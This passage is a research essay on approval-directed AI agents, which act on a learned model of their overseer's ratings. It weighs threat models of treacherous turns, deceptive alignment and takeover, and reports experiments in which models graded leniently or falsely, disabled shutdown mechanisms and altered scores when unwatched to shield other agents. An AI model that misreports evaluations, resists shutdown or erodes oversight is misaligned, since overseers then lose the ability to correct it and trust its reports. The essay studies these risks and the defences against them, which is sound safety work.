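*Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the argument by the writer gwern, considers judges who live the possible lives one after another. A judge who remembers earlier lives will experience later ones differently. Forgetting each life before starting the next avoids this, but the judge then has to recover all the memories at the end to compare them. Remembering a life from a viewpoint shaped by many others may be very different from living it, and the process might drive the judge insane.

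The same difficulty applies to the supplier's offer. Hugh might have to run a business for two years without controlling its orders to know what that is like. A simulated Hugh who had done so would know, but he might no longer care about control in the way that made the question hard.

A LessWrong article co-written by the user crazy88 discusses two further objections of Sobel's. The first is that a person's informed views would change over time, so their many informed selves would give conflicting advice, and it would be arbitrary to pick the self at one particular moment. Christiano picks one of these selves by asking for Hugh's view after a few hours. He does so because this Hugh is easy to predict and close to normal life, but neither reason shows that this Hugh is right. The second objection is that an informed self accustomed to perfection might decide that the actual person would be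 better off dead.

Connie Rosati, another philosopher, criticized full information theories in 1995. According to a review by Norlin (1995), she argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. She also worries about how much a person would have to change to become fully informed. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends the theories against her and, according to gwern's summary, welcomes changes in desire that come from more information. That seems right for the woman who learns that her marriage would fail. It is less clearly right when someone can get the information only through an experience that also changes them in other ways.

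crazy88 and a co-author think that Sobel's objections may do less damage to a method for AI than to a philosophical theory. A definition of value has to be right in every case, whereas a method for finding out what someone values can be useful even if it sometimes errs. They suggest simulating many versions of a person, who have developed along different paths, and letting them vote and trade. This combines the conflicting voices and makes the memory loss unnecessary. But no member of this parliament would have lived every life, and if most paths led to insanity, a random selection would produce a mostly insane parliament.

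Gwern rejects Sobel's premise that the judge must never err, because an agent following any nontrivial ethical system may sometimes err. Gwern also dismisses the objections about insanity and contempt because they treat an ideal system as if it were human. That reply works for an abstract judge but not for an accurate simulation of Hugh, which would go mad whenever the real Hugh would.

### Values outside familiar conditions

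Unfamiliar situations, like long deliberation, could change a person's values. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), Dai pointed out that machine-learning systems often fail on unfamiliar inputs and on inputs designed to fool them, and saw no reason to expect human values to be different. Dai suspected that people judge sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define range of situations. Even an AI that was trying to help might therefore accidentally corrupt people's values by taking them outside that range.

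One reader asked how someone's values could be wrong about what that person values, since there seems to be nothing else to check them against. Dai had no formal answer, but thought that people's judgements probably become more or less random in unfamiliar situations, and that it would be a mistake to treat random judgements as someone's real values.

Another researcher thought the comparison with machines was weaker than it looked, because explicit human reasoning has worked well in conditions far from those in which people evolved, whereas image classifiers can fail on images very close to their training data. Dai agreed that intuition and explicit reasoning can check each other, and that people feel confused when the two disagree. But both can be wrong in the same direction, as the success of cults and conspiracy theories suggests. Dai also doubted that this check would withstand a much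 stronger search for persuasive arguments.

The historical record supports the other researcher's view in the case of gradual changes, which gave people time to see the results and hear from others who disagreed. It is weak evidence about a simulated Hugh who spends years of subjective time alone with one question.

### Error, corruption or learning

Imagine that Arthur asks how Hugh would rate the supplier's offer after a year of thought. The simulated Hugh rates it at 0.95 and explains that his need for control was only fear. There are at least three possible explanations:

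- **Error:** the real Hugh would still be wary after such a year, and the model has gone wrong, perhaps through accumulated error.
- **Corruption:** the real Hugh would change in the same way, but only because isolation wore him down or because he fell for a bad argument.
- **Learning:** the real Hugh would change in the same way, for good reasons.

Whether the model made an error is a question of fact, but nobody can answer it directly without giving the real Hugh a year in the same conditions. Telling corruption from learning also requires a standard for what counts as a good reason. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* asks what a person would want after hearing more arguments, "so long as the arguments weren't hacking my brain", which assumes we already know which arguments do that.

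Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, explains why the standard is so hard to find. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. The patterns probably aren't conscious, and he can't explain their appeal in terms the present Carlsmith would understand. When Carlsmith leans towards creating a world of happy puppies instead, galaxy Joe tells him that this would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe may have discovered something precious, or he may have changed into something alien. If a person's good is whatever their ideal self would value, no further fact could settle which has happened.

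His more ordinary example is a novel that contains no falsehoods but turns most readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about the novel may consider it brainwashing, but would consider it an insight after reading it.

The philosopher David Enoch questions why a theory like this should require ideal conditions. We charge a watch's battery because the watch is supposed to track the real time. If the watch's reading determined what time it was, we would have no such reason to charge it. Similarly, if Hugh's considered rating made an action right, four calm hours would be no better than four hours with a fever. Anyone who prefers the calm hours is relying on some other standard, even if they can't say what it is.

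### Endorsement at each step

One possible test is to let Hugh change only in small steps, each of which he approves. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Christiano favoured "little baby steps each of which ratifies the next". Every evening, a saved copy of yesterday's Hugh could read today's notes and decide whether the deliberation should continue. This would catch sudden changes, such as the simulated Hugh going from wary of suppliers to devoted to one in a single day.

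Gradual changes could still get through. Suppose each day's Hugh cares 1% less about control than the previous day's, and every copy finds this too small to matter. After 100 days he has 37% of his original concern left, and after a year less than 3%. Having the original Hugh judge every copy would prevent this, but he might also reject real insights he couldn't yet understand.

Letting the changed Hugh judge the process is even worse. Carlsmith notes that someone brainwashed into wanting as many paperclips as possible would probably endorse the brainwashing, because they would think it had shown them what to pursue. In other cases, the changed person would reject every outcome. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes a person who will prefer being unmarried if they marry, and being married if they don't. They have to choose, and they will regret either choice.

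Adding judges doesn't give the test an obvious stopping point. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself who think for a thousand years before approving each step, then asks why there shouldn't be a hundred copies or a billion years. Christiano also thought small steps would soon stop being a useful guide. They could help people fix the most urgent and obvious problems, but people would then face hard questions about which further changes were best.

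### Agreement between separate runs

Developers could also run the deliberation many times, varying the order in which Hugh meets the arguments and incidental details such as the weather. If the runs reached very different conclusions, his conclusion would depend more on chance than on good reasons. Agreement between the runs would be strong evidence against random faults. If each run independently had a one in ten chance of going wrong, a majority of twenty runs would go wrong less than one time in a million.

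Real runs would all use the same model and share its biases, as the digital twins did, so they would not be independent. Even exact copies of Hugh could all make the same mistake. Carlsmith considers the possibility that some idea would take over every version of him on the way to full information, whatever precautions they took. Every run would then agree, and we could not tell from their agreement whether they had learned something or been misled.

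Disagreement between runs doesn't always mean that something went wrong. Some runs might end with Hugh selling the business and others with him expanding it, and both could be good lives for him. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* says that a good account of well-being doesn't have to rank every pair of lives, just as a good definition of baldness doesn't have to classify every head.

Partial agreement is still useful. If the runs divide between a short trial and refusing the offer, but all reject a ten-year contract, Arthur has good reason to avoid it. Carlsmith similarly says that his possible ideal selves might disagree about a great deal, but hardly any of them would want to spend their resources on eating bricks.

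### Asking the real Hugh

The real Hugh could instead read the transcript and say whether he recognises himself in it. He is well placed to notice errors. For example, he might see at once that he would never have forgotten the garden chairs. But he could not read a year of thoughts in an afternoon, and a summary might leave out the step where the reasoning went wrong.

A more basic difficulty is that a transcript that could convince the simulated Hugh may also convince the real one. If he agrees with it, he may have learned something, or the same bad argument may have corrupted him too. Telling him only the conclusion and how the simulated Hugh spent the year would protect him from the argument but give him little basis for judging the conclusion. If he rejects the conclusion, it may be because he hasn't had the experiences that led to it. On Sobel's view, reading about them might not be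 enough.

Carlsmith also discusses testing how the persuasion worked. If a speaker could have convinced Hugh of anything, his new belief counts for little. Developers could rerun the year with equally polished arguments for the opposite conclusion and see whether the simulated Hugh accepted those too.

This test would catch some kinds of manipulation, but it would also count against some ordinary attachments. People come to love whichever town and family they grow up in, and few would call that brainwashing. The test would miss an argument that corrupts people because of its particular content, since the opposite argument would not have the same effect.

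Carlsmith concludes that a person has to choose how much authority to give their possible selves. A friend of his was distressed by the thought that his ideal self might be like the Harry Potter villain Voldemort. Carlsmith answered that the friend could simply reject that self. Hugh can't do this under Arthur's rule, because Arthur acts on the predicted rating without asking whether Hugh accepts the person who would give it.

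## How a simulated reasoner's aims could reach the agent's actions

The approval predictor gives Arthur only a number for each action, and Arthur takes the action with the highest number. A simulated Hugh can therefore affect the world only by changing which action gets the highest number.

The simulated Hugh's aims could affect Arthur's actions in two ways. Suppose the simulated Hugh cares a little less than the real Hugh about controlling his own orders, and the question is whether to accept the supplier's software. He might decide that the saving is worth it and honestly answer 0.7, where the real Hugh would answer 0.5. Or he might understand that a machine will act on his answer, and so answer 1 to get Arthur to accept, even though he privately thinks accepting deserves 0.5.

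### What each kind of rater needs

Both raters need access to the output, meaning their judgement must at least partly determine the predicted rating. If the prediction gives equal weight to the simulated Hugh's verdict and to remembered cases, a verdict that is 0.2 too high raises the prediction by only 0.1.

This is enough for an honest rater to cause a single bad choice. To push Arthur's choices steadily in one direction, he must also have the same distorted aims from one question to the next. He probably will if the distortion lies in the network's fixed weights, but not if it came from a stray thought in one deliberation.

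Consistent aims matter much more to a strategic rater, because he can achieve little alone. When Arthur compares three replies, a separate copy of the simulated Hugh may rate each one without seeing the others. The second reply then wins only if its copy rates it high and the other two copies rate theirs low. Without communicating, the copies can coordinate this only if they all want the same thing and can all tell which replies serve it. At three replies per email, a scheme that takes twenty emails would need sixty copies to cooperate.

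A strategic rater also needs to know that his ratings lead to actions. The simulated Hugh can know this without working out that he is a simulation, because the real Hugh already knows that Arthur acts on his approval, so a well-simulated Hugh knows it too. People often grade for effect, as when a teacher marks up a borderline essay so that the student passes the year. If the real Hugh would do the same, an accurate predictor should copy him. This becomes a problem when the simulated Hugh grades for effect with slightly different aims from the real Hugh's.

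If the simulated Hugh discovered that he was a simulation, self-preservation would give him a further motive, which is to prolong the computation that ends when he gives his number. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an AI trained on human text can be expected to absorb the full range of human goals, especially self-preservation and power-seeking. A more faithful simulation would not remove this motive, because the real Hugh also wants to preserve himself. The aim is copied accurately, and only the "me" it refers to has changed.

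### Christiano's case for graceful failure

In 2014, Christiano expected most mistakes about the overseer, Hugh, to be harmless. In his essay on Arbital, he expected simple misunderstandings of Hugh to leave the agent, Arthur, "inert rather than actively malicious". If Hugh felt apathetic and rated actions superficially, Arthur would become lackadaisical rather than aggressively pursue a flawed version of Hugh's values, and somebody would soon notice the problem. Hugh could guard against deeper misunderstandings by giving a high rating to the action of consulting him.

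He discussed a worse possibility under the heading "Treacherous turn", meaning the moment when a system that has behaved well out of caution stops behaving well. Suppose the developers accidentally specify the wrong overseer, a rational mind with its own aims. It would approve only of actions that look reasonable to Hugh, because otherwise Hugh would find and fix the bug, and the overseer would lose its influence.

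Christiano did not think this a big problem. Developers who tried to describe Hugh and got it wrong would be unlikely to end up with another mind of his ability by accident. He listed three possible exceptions and called them mostly obscure:

- Someone other than Hugh might enter false ratings into the training data.
- Arthur might come to believe that he lives in a simulation run by someone who wants to manipulate him.
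- The simplest explanation of Hugh's ratings might be a program that mimics them in order to influence Arthur.

In 2016, Christiano developed the last exception into a longer argument, in which intelligent beings elsewhere broadcast imitations of human behaviour to try to steer whoever is predicting it. Cohen and Hutter reply that these beings would have to pick our world out of all the worlds worth influencing. A predictor could leave out the beings and assume that its data come from one such world, which is a shorter explanation and fits the data just as well. That seems a good reason to give the beings little weight, though Christiano claimed only that his argument might be correct.

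A nearly accurate simulation of Hugh is not on Christiano's list, but his reassurance does not cover it well. He assumes that a failed specification would almost never pick out another agent by accident. But training brings a learned predictor closer to Hugh, so if it stops short, the result weighs options almost as Hugh does. If the predictor works by reasoning at all, a slightly inaccurate simulation is quite likely to be another capable mind.

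A simulated Hugh with distorted aims would probably take them for Hugh's own, and so would see no reason to deceive anyone about them. Christiano's treacherous overseer, by contrast, hides its aims because it knows that they differ from Hugh's. Hugh may still miss the distortion, because the simulated Hugh shares nearly all of his sense of what looks reasonable. Most of what the simulated Hugh honestly approves will therefore look reasonable to Hugh at a glance, and Hugh would find the difference only by thinking at length about the right kind of question.

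### Why a power grab would be a poor imitation

Cohen and Hutter's general argument starts with training, which rewards an imitation learner for becoming harder to tell apart from a human. No human has ever taken control of humanity, and very few who did would then accept human extinction. A learner that took control and accepted extinction would therefore be failing to imitate humans in two obvious ways. They conclude that anyone who predicts such a failure has to show that every step leading to it is plausible.

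Barnett's objection, that people may have lacked the ability rather than the wish, applies to Arthur too. But in Arthur, unlike in the other design, the part that imitates Hugh only rates actions, so the relevant evidence is what people have approved of. People have often approved of giving someone else enormous power, as the Roman Senate did when it made Julius Caesar dictator for life in 44 BC. A predictor that rated such a handover highly would not be obviously wrong about people in general, even if it was badly wrong about Hugh.

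The half of the argument that concerns extinction carries over much better. Hardly anyone would approve of human extinction after hours of thought, so a predictor that rated it highly would be a very poor model of Hugh.

### The part that decides what to think about

Cohen and Hutter then respond to specific accounts of how an imitator could become dangerous. One, which they reconstruct from a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky, starts from the idea that a predictor must sometimes decide what to think about next in order to predict well. Those decisions serve the goal of accurate prediction, and nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources. The part of the predictor that directs attention might therefore try to take control of humanity and devote all resources to prediction.

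The proposed answer depends on what the simulated reasoner would believe about its own actions. Its past actions have changed only the calculation around it, so a simple model in which its choices affect only that calculation explains all its past experience. A model in which its choices also affect a computer on Earth, and through it the outside world, is more complex because it has to specify what each possible choice would do there. An agent that prefers simple explanations should favour the simpler model. It may know a great deal about Earth, as it must to predict people, without ever treating Earth as something it can change.

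A calculation could in principle affect the world by making the hardware misbehave, but engineers work hard to prevent this. An attention director that doesn't believe it can affect anything outside the calculation would have no reason to look for such a fault.

This answer mostly holds for the attention director in Arthur's predictor, provided that each prediction is scored separately during training. It is weaker if the predictor keeps learning while Arthur works, because its data then include the results of its own earlier ratings. It doesn't apply to the simulated Hugh, because he has copies of Hugh's beliefs, including Hugh's lifelong belief that his decisions affect the world. An attention director has only the beliefs that made it useful for prediction.

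### A plan that nobody carries out

Another account comes from Yudkowsky, who remarked in 2023 that anything able to simulate a human planner must contain the ability to plan. As Cohen and Hutter restate it, the planning part would discover that taking control of people is the best way to achieve its goals, and would then take control.

They reply first that human planning is "a bit lazy" and fairly good. An imitator does not need planning that would use every available resource to reach a goal.

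Their more basic reply is that a planner needs a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of what each action does. Suppose an imitator's planner works out how to manufacture computers by typing emails and using a bank account. It returns a list of keystrokes, which the machine stores in memory without sending any emails or spending any money. The calculation itself would be dangerous only if the planner were given a different problem, in which the available actions are changes to that memory, and imitating a person who makes plans never poses that problem.

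In Arthur's design, the simulated Hugh considers a real action that Arthur is ready to take, and Arthur uses the answer to help decide whether to take it. Byrnes describes the design as moving a learned stand-in for the overseer out of the environment and into the agent's own thinking, where it evaluates plans. So the argument that a plan stays in memory fails for Arthur, at least when the plan is among the actions being rated.

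Byrnes sees a possible advantage in this arrangement and compares it to pride. Someone who takes pride in being honest may imagine how an admired friend would react to each plan. A scheme to trick the friend into thinking them honest looks bad even if it would work, because the imagined friend disapproves as soon as the scheme is considered. In the same way, a simulated Hugh should reject a plan to brainwash the real one. This protection lasts only while the imagined person resembles the real one. A reader of Byrnes's post doubted that anything would correct the imagined approval if it diverged from what is actually good.

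Cohen and Hutter's reply still partly holds, because the simulated Hugh can only score what another part of Arthur proposes and can't carry out a plan of his own. If Arthur is choosing between three ordinary replies to a supplier, even a hostile rater could do only limited harm. With 10,000 candidates, there is more likely to be one that suits the simulated Hugh. Selection for overrated actions favours that candidate even if he rates honestly.

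The same point limits their reply about lazy planning. The simulated Hugh may well be too lazy to think of an extreme action, but Arthur's search can still find it, and the simulated Hugh then only has to like it when he sees it.

### An agent that waits for its chance

The third story is deceptive alignment. Hubinger and colleagues describe an inner optimizer that performs well during training only because doing so serves its own objective. Once it no longer needs to perform well, it stops and pursues that objective instead.

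The original argument concerned systems trained by reinforcement, so Cohen and Hutter adapt it to imitation before answering it. In their version, the agent lets the network imitate humans accurately so that training will leave the agent unchanged, and then pursues its own aims after deployment.

Cohen and Hutter doubt that such an agent would have the beliefs it needs. It would have to think that it lives in a program on Earth, that its outputs affect how training changes it, and that its later outputs will affect the world. But to predict accurately, it doesn't need to consider anything beyond the next update. It doesn't even need a view about what "it" is, since a planner can compare the results of possible actions without identifying itself with any part of the world.

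They also doubt that the agent could survive training. They argue that some other part of the network has to do the imitating, and that the agent's only useful job is to approve the result every time. Training should therefore replace the agent with a constant "yes", or put its parameters to better use.

They admit that this argument is not conclusive, because the same parameters might both imitate and decide whether to imitate. Even then, they expect the unneeded ability to fade. They compare this to a network that has learned to recognise both pictures and music, and would gradually get worse at music if it were then trained only on pictures.

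This is a strong argument against a separate schemer waiting behind the simulated Hugh. It is much weaker against the simulated Hugh himself, because his weighing of options produces the rating, so training favors keeping him. Training will correct his aims where they lead to wrong ratings, but it can't correct a difference from the real Hugh's aims that never shows up in the training data.

The argument also assumes that developers train the predictor purely by imitation. If they reward it for reaching the right rating by whatever means, its training becomes more like the reinforcement learning that Hubinger and colleagues had in mind. Cohen and Hutter's reassurance doesn't cover that case. They conclude that regulators can treat imitation learners leniently but will have to restrict capable agents that plan over the long term. Arthur fits neither description, since he considers one action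 at a time but searches for the best-rated one.

### Graders who know what their grades will do

Experiments with language models as judges give some evidence about both kinds of rater. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, asked three models to label 1,520 fixed responses as safe or unsafe. In some versions, they added a sentence to the instructions telling the judges that low scores would lead to the evaluated model being retrained or permanently shut down, or that high scores would lead to it being deployed to millions of users.

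The judges usually became more lenient, especially on subtly harmful answers, such as a description of dangerous household reactions that left out the safety warnings. The effect was largest in a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which labelled 33.1% of one set of subtly harmful answers unsafe without the extra sentence and 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to wide deployment.

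A judge reasoning about consequences should have become stricter before a wide release. A keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning also found no mention of the consequences. Gupta and colleagues therefore attribute the effect to a trained habit of avoiding conflict rather than to strategy. But they did not test adding a neutral sentence, so part of the shift may be a reaction to a longer prompt. Under either explanation, the judges look more like honest raters with a bias than like strategic ones.

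Other experiments have found behavior closer to strategy. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, put eight models in situations where doing their job properly would lead to another model's shutdown. In one task, described in a later replication called *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a model has to grade another agent on a year of financial results. The results show steady losses, so company rules require a C, which triggers the other agent's shutdown.

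All eight models sometimes protected the other agent without being asked, for example by introducing errors into their answers or disabling the shutdown process. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), some pretended to grade accurately when they thought humans were watching but altered the scores when they thought nobody was. Christiano's treacherous overseer would behave similarly.

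The replication covered five of the models and showed the same trend in most scenarios, though the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. When Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its written reasoning nearly always mentioned the conflict with its instructions and gave a justification, so it seems to have been aware that it was misbehaving, unlike the judges in the safety tests.

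The replication also replaced the other agent with a human employee who would be fired for a low grade, and the models protected the human about as much as they had protected the agent. Their behaviour therefore looks more like a manager's reluctance to get a colleague fired than like loyalty between machines. That reluctance is common in human text, and a simulated Hugh could have too much of it.

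Not every model responds by cheating. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* tested four models on shutdown decisions and found three patterns: strategically overriding the instructions, refusing on principle, and complying fully. Hugh would at least learn from an open refusal that something was wrong, but an approval predictor that can only output a number cannot refuse.

None of these graders simulated a particular person, and the experiments made the stakes explicit to them. Arthur's questions would often make the stakes explicit too. For example, "How good would it be to give the supplier's software control of the orders?" describes the effect of a high rating.

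### A thousand decisions about handing over control

Serious harm does not require strategy. Suppose that over several years, Arthur faces 1,000 decisions about whether to hand one of Hugh's tasks to software, such as setting a price or approving a refund. For each decision, let d be the considered rating Hugh would give to handing the task over minus the one he would give to keeping it. Suppose d is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, so Hugh would hand over about 500 of the tasks.

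Two simulated Hughs rate honestly. One slightly undervalues control and always rates handing it over 0.05 too high. The other makes independent errors in its ratings, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05.

| | Constant error | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks handed over | 691 | 500 |
| Handed over wrongly | 191 | 74 |
| Kept wrongly | 0 | 74 |
| Total rating lost through wrong choices | 4.7 | 4.2 |

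By the last row, the two simulations are almost equally good. Every wrong choice is between options Hugh rates almost equally, so each does little harm by his standards. But the independent errors roughly cancel out and leave him with about as much control as he wanted, while the constant error leaves him with 309 tasks instead of 500.

Hugh would also have trouble noticing. If his ratings vary by about 0.1 when he rates the same thing twice, he would need around 16 checked handovers before an average discrepancy of 0.05 stood out clearly. If he checks one decision in a thousand, that takes about 23,000 decisions.

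The harm is greater when the decisions concern oversight itself, because each wrong one makes the bias harder to find. If 20 of the 1,000 decisions are about matters such as whether Hugh keeps reading Arthur's logs, the constant error wrongly gives up oversight in about four of them, compared with one or two for the independent errors.

Hugh's other values could limit the damage. He would probably guard his remaining control more closely as it shrank. Suppose each task handed over lowers his rating of the next handover by 0.0005, and the simulation captures this. After 100 extra handovers, the total reduction would cancel the error of 0.05, and the excess would stop growing. If the simulation missed this change in Hugh, his caution would not limit the excess.

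Independent errors can be more dangerous than a constant error. Suppose handovers are permanent but the software company can repeat a request that Arthur has refused. If Hugh would rate a handover 0.06 below keeping the task, Arthur always refuses it under the constant error but accepts it 11.5% of the time under independent errors. If the company rewords the request each time and each version gets a fresh error, the chance that at least one of 20 requests succeeds is 91%.

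*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about whether real reward models lean towards handing over control. It studies conversations in which people let an AI assistant make personal judgements and decisions for them. The researchers wrote 360 prompts to invite this, sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used a reward model to pick the best. Picking from more answers did not much change the share of disempowering ones, so this reward model had no strong bias in either direction. However, the prompts were artificial, and the model that classified the answers was inconsistent.

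Users themselves gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that could disempower them, but much less often than average when the conversation showed that they had already acted on the AI's judgement or advice, often with regret. An approval predictor that learned mainly from quick ratings could therefore undervalue control, as the example assumes, even if the same people would value it properly after seeing the results.

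## Ways to keep the simulated overseer faithful or limit its influence

If an approval predictor learns from quick ratings to undervalue control, it could keep handing over Hugh's tasks for years. Most proposals for preventing this aim to make the simulated Hugh more faithful or to consult the real Hugh when the predictor is uncertain, but one would avoid modelling him at all.

### Asking for less thought

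The simplest change is to ask Arthur to predict the rating Hugh would give after fifteen minutes at his desk instead of four hours. In the earlier example with 0.001 nats of divergence per thought, the simulated Hugh's chance of accepting the supplier's offer could then differ from the real Hugh's by at most about 0.17, instead of about 0.7. The shorter period also gives isolation or a bad argument less time to change his values.

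The real Hugh also has time to give fifteen-minute ratings. He could give sixteen of them in the time one four-hour rating takes, so Christiano's random checks would test the quantity that Arthur predicts.

Giving the simulated overseer less time to think worsens its judgement on hard questions, since fifteen minutes may not be enough to find the clause that lets the supplier raise its prices. It also doesn't correct errors that are there from the start, such as a bias towards new technology.

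In 2014 Christiano proposed starting with simple agents and simple overseers and gradually extending both, using the assistants built so far to help with each extension. Suppose Hugh has fifteen minutes to think, during which he can put four questions to predictors of what he would conclude after fifteen minutes. Together, Hugh and the four simulated Hughs do 75 minutes of thinking. If he can instead put four questions to predictors of that whole arrangement, the total is 315 minutes, although no simulated Hugh thinks for more than fifteen.

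Christiano thought this required only that each overseer approve of the next extension and be able to recognise a real improvement. One reader saw a danger in letting Arthur change overseers at all, because someone who wanted to control Arthur would then have to manipulate Hugh only once, into handing over the role, instead of influencing every decision.

Yudkowsky doubted in 2018 that short pieces of thought could add up to long ones. He imagined workers who start the day knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening. He asked how they could invent a training method based on second derivatives, for which there is no everyday metaphor, unless they were carrying out a program that none of them understood. Christiano thought they disagreed about how far mental work can be divided. The supplier's offer seems to divide fairly well into questions about law, stock and prices. The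 question of how much Hugh would mind losing control may be harder to divide, because someone has to consider all the answers together.

### Asking Hugh when the models disagree

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues) retells a well-known story about a neural network that the US army built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did suspiciously well, but it had learned to measure brightness, because its training pictures showed all the Soviet tanks on sunny days and all the American ones on cloudy days. A better learner would have detected that its training data included no Soviet tanks under cloud and requested clarification.

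Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an imitator that asks in this way. It is a detailed version of the pessimistic imitator that later work proposed as an alternative to the usual KL penalty. If Hugh is the person it imitates, it works as follows:

1. The imitator starts with a list of models of Hugh, each of which gives a probability for every action in every situation. Each model has a prior weight, and the weights add up to 1.
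2. Whenever Hugh himself chooses an action, the imitator multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that action, and then rescales the weights. The imitator's own actions don't count as evidence.
3. It ranks the models by weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those above it, where α is a small number that the developers choose.
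4. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives.
5. It acts with those probabilities. They usually add up to less than 1, and with the probability left over it asks Hugh to choose.

Suppose that a supplier wants another week, that α is 0.01, and that the imitator has four models of Hugh:

| Model | Weight | Grant the week | Ask the reason | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
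| A | 0.600 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| B | 0.300 | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| C | 0.099 | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| D (dropped) | 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| **Imitator** | | 30% | 40% | 0% |

The imitator's probabilities add up to 70%, so it consults Hugh the other 30% of the time. If he asks the reason, A's weight falls to about 0.50, B's rises to 0.38 and C's to 0.12. The imitator never refuses on its own as long as a plausible model predicts that Hugh wouldn't.

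### What the guarantee promises

Let w be the prior weight of the model that matches Hugh exactly. Cohen and colleagues prove that this model stays on the kept list for ever with probability at least 1 − α/w. If w is 0.01 and α is 0.0001, that is 99%. They also limit how often the imitator asks. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t and |A| is the number of possible actions, then:

expected total of θₜ³ over all steps ≤ |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

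Because the total is finite, questions must become rarer, though they may never stop. As long as the true model stays on the list, the imitator's behaviour converges to Hugh's. Events that would be extremely unlikely with Hugh in charge also remain unlikely with the imitator in charge, provided the world doesn't react to which of them acted. The upper limit on such an event's probability under the imitator shrinks only slowly as its probability under Hugh falls, so the guarantee is strongest for things he would practically never do.

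These results hold in settings where the learner can't restart a task. DAgger and similar methods assume it can, but Hugh can't restart a relationship with a supplier after an insulting email.

The formula is almost useless as a practical forecast. With three actions and the values above, the right-hand side is about 7 × 10¹⁵, so the formula would hold even if the imitator asked Hugh about each of its first seven quadrillion decisions.

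The paper's small simulation is more encouraging. In it, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients by choosing four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. A client leaves once the recommendations clearly don't fit their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million models of the agent. Each run had 32,768 steps, of which about 12,000 called for a recommendation. The imitator asked the agent for an average of 487 of these, or about 4%, and no client left in any of the 20 runs.

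If Arthur handled 1,000 emails a month and asked Hugh about 4% of them, Hugh would have forty questions to answer. This would take him 160 hours, a full-time job, if each answer took four hours, but ten hours if each took fifteen minutes.

### When every model is wrong in the same way

The guarantee depends on one of the models matching Hugh exactly. Cohen and colleagues admit that this is often unrealistic, since "there will always be mismatch" between a person and a computer model. They think it plausible that if the closest model rarely causes some bad event, the imitator will rarely cause it too, but they have not proved this. Developers must also set α well below w without knowing w.

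The method detects disagreement among the models, so it can't detect a concern that is missing from all of them. For example, if all the models share the digital twins' bias towards technology, they will agree that Hugh would accept the supplier's software, and the imitator will accept it without asking.

Because the imitator doesn't search for the highest-rated action, it avoids overrated ones but also misses good replies that Hugh wouldn't have thought of.

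An earlier design that inspired it does search. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that keeps just enough of its most likely models of the world to cover, say, 95% of its belief. It then picks the plan with the highest expected reward under the least favourable of those models. When a mentor seems likely to do sufficiently better, the agent lets the mentor choose. With enough pessimism, the agent will very probably never be the first to cause any event of a given kind, even if its designers can't specify which events worry them. However, no real computer can run the ideal version.

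Arthur could treat Hugh's ratings similarly. Suppose three equally plausible models of Hugh's ratings give the supplier's software 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, and a short trial 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. The software has the higher average, 0.63 against 0.57, but the trial has the higher minimum, so a pessimistic Arthur would choose the trial. Without the third model, he would choose the software.

### Why Christiano gave up on comparing many predictors

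Christiano once considered using disagreement on a much larger scale. As Yudkowsky described the plan, developers would train a million capable predictors, diverse enough that at least one simply tried to predict faithfully. Wherever the predictors disagreed, a real person would answer the question, and the developers would discard the predictors that were wrong. This could expose an inner optimizer that predicts well for a long time and then slips in a bad answer.

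Running a million predictors takes a million times as much computation as running one. Christiano agreed that this would make the approach unworkable, and thought even a tenfold slowdown would be almost hopeless. He had hoped that one network could represent the whole collection implicitly. By 2018 he had become "quite pessimistic" about this too, partly because even a million predictors might not be enough. He had more hope for verification and transparency, which examine how a predictor reaches its answers.

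### Approving each step of the reasoning

Christiano earlier proposed applying the approval rule to Arthur's internal calculations as well. Arthur would carry out a calculation because Hugh would approve of it. If the predictor were about to have the simulated Hugh compare delivery vans, it would first estimate whether the real Hugh would approve of that as the next thought. He probably wouldn't, since nobody has mentioned the garden chairs yet. This check addresses errors as they enter the simulation, before they accumulate.

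It might also make the agent search less for actions that Hugh overrates. Christiano thought that an agent would not try to exploit Hugh's mistakes if Hugh also approved of how it searched.

One reader doubted that this would do more than move the errors down a level. A predictor that is wrong about which actions Hugh approves of may well be wrong about which thoughts he approves of. Predicting his approval of a thought is also a calculation, which would itself need approval. Christiano accepted that the process has to stop somewhere, since a program moves data between registers simply because that is its next instruction. Below some level, the system would run on fixed rules and learned habits that nobody supervises directly.

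Labels would be scarce too. There is much more data about cause and effect than about what one person approves of, and a four-hour deliberation could contain nearly a thousand thoughts for Hugh to judge.

In 2014 Christiano thought approval-direction probably could not work for systems that developers find by searching through opaque candidates and testing only their behaviour. He later withdrew this conclusion in a note. Training a neural network is roughly this kind of search, and he had come to think it could probably produce approval-directed agents. He made systems trained this way his main priority.

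### Giving the overseer enough information

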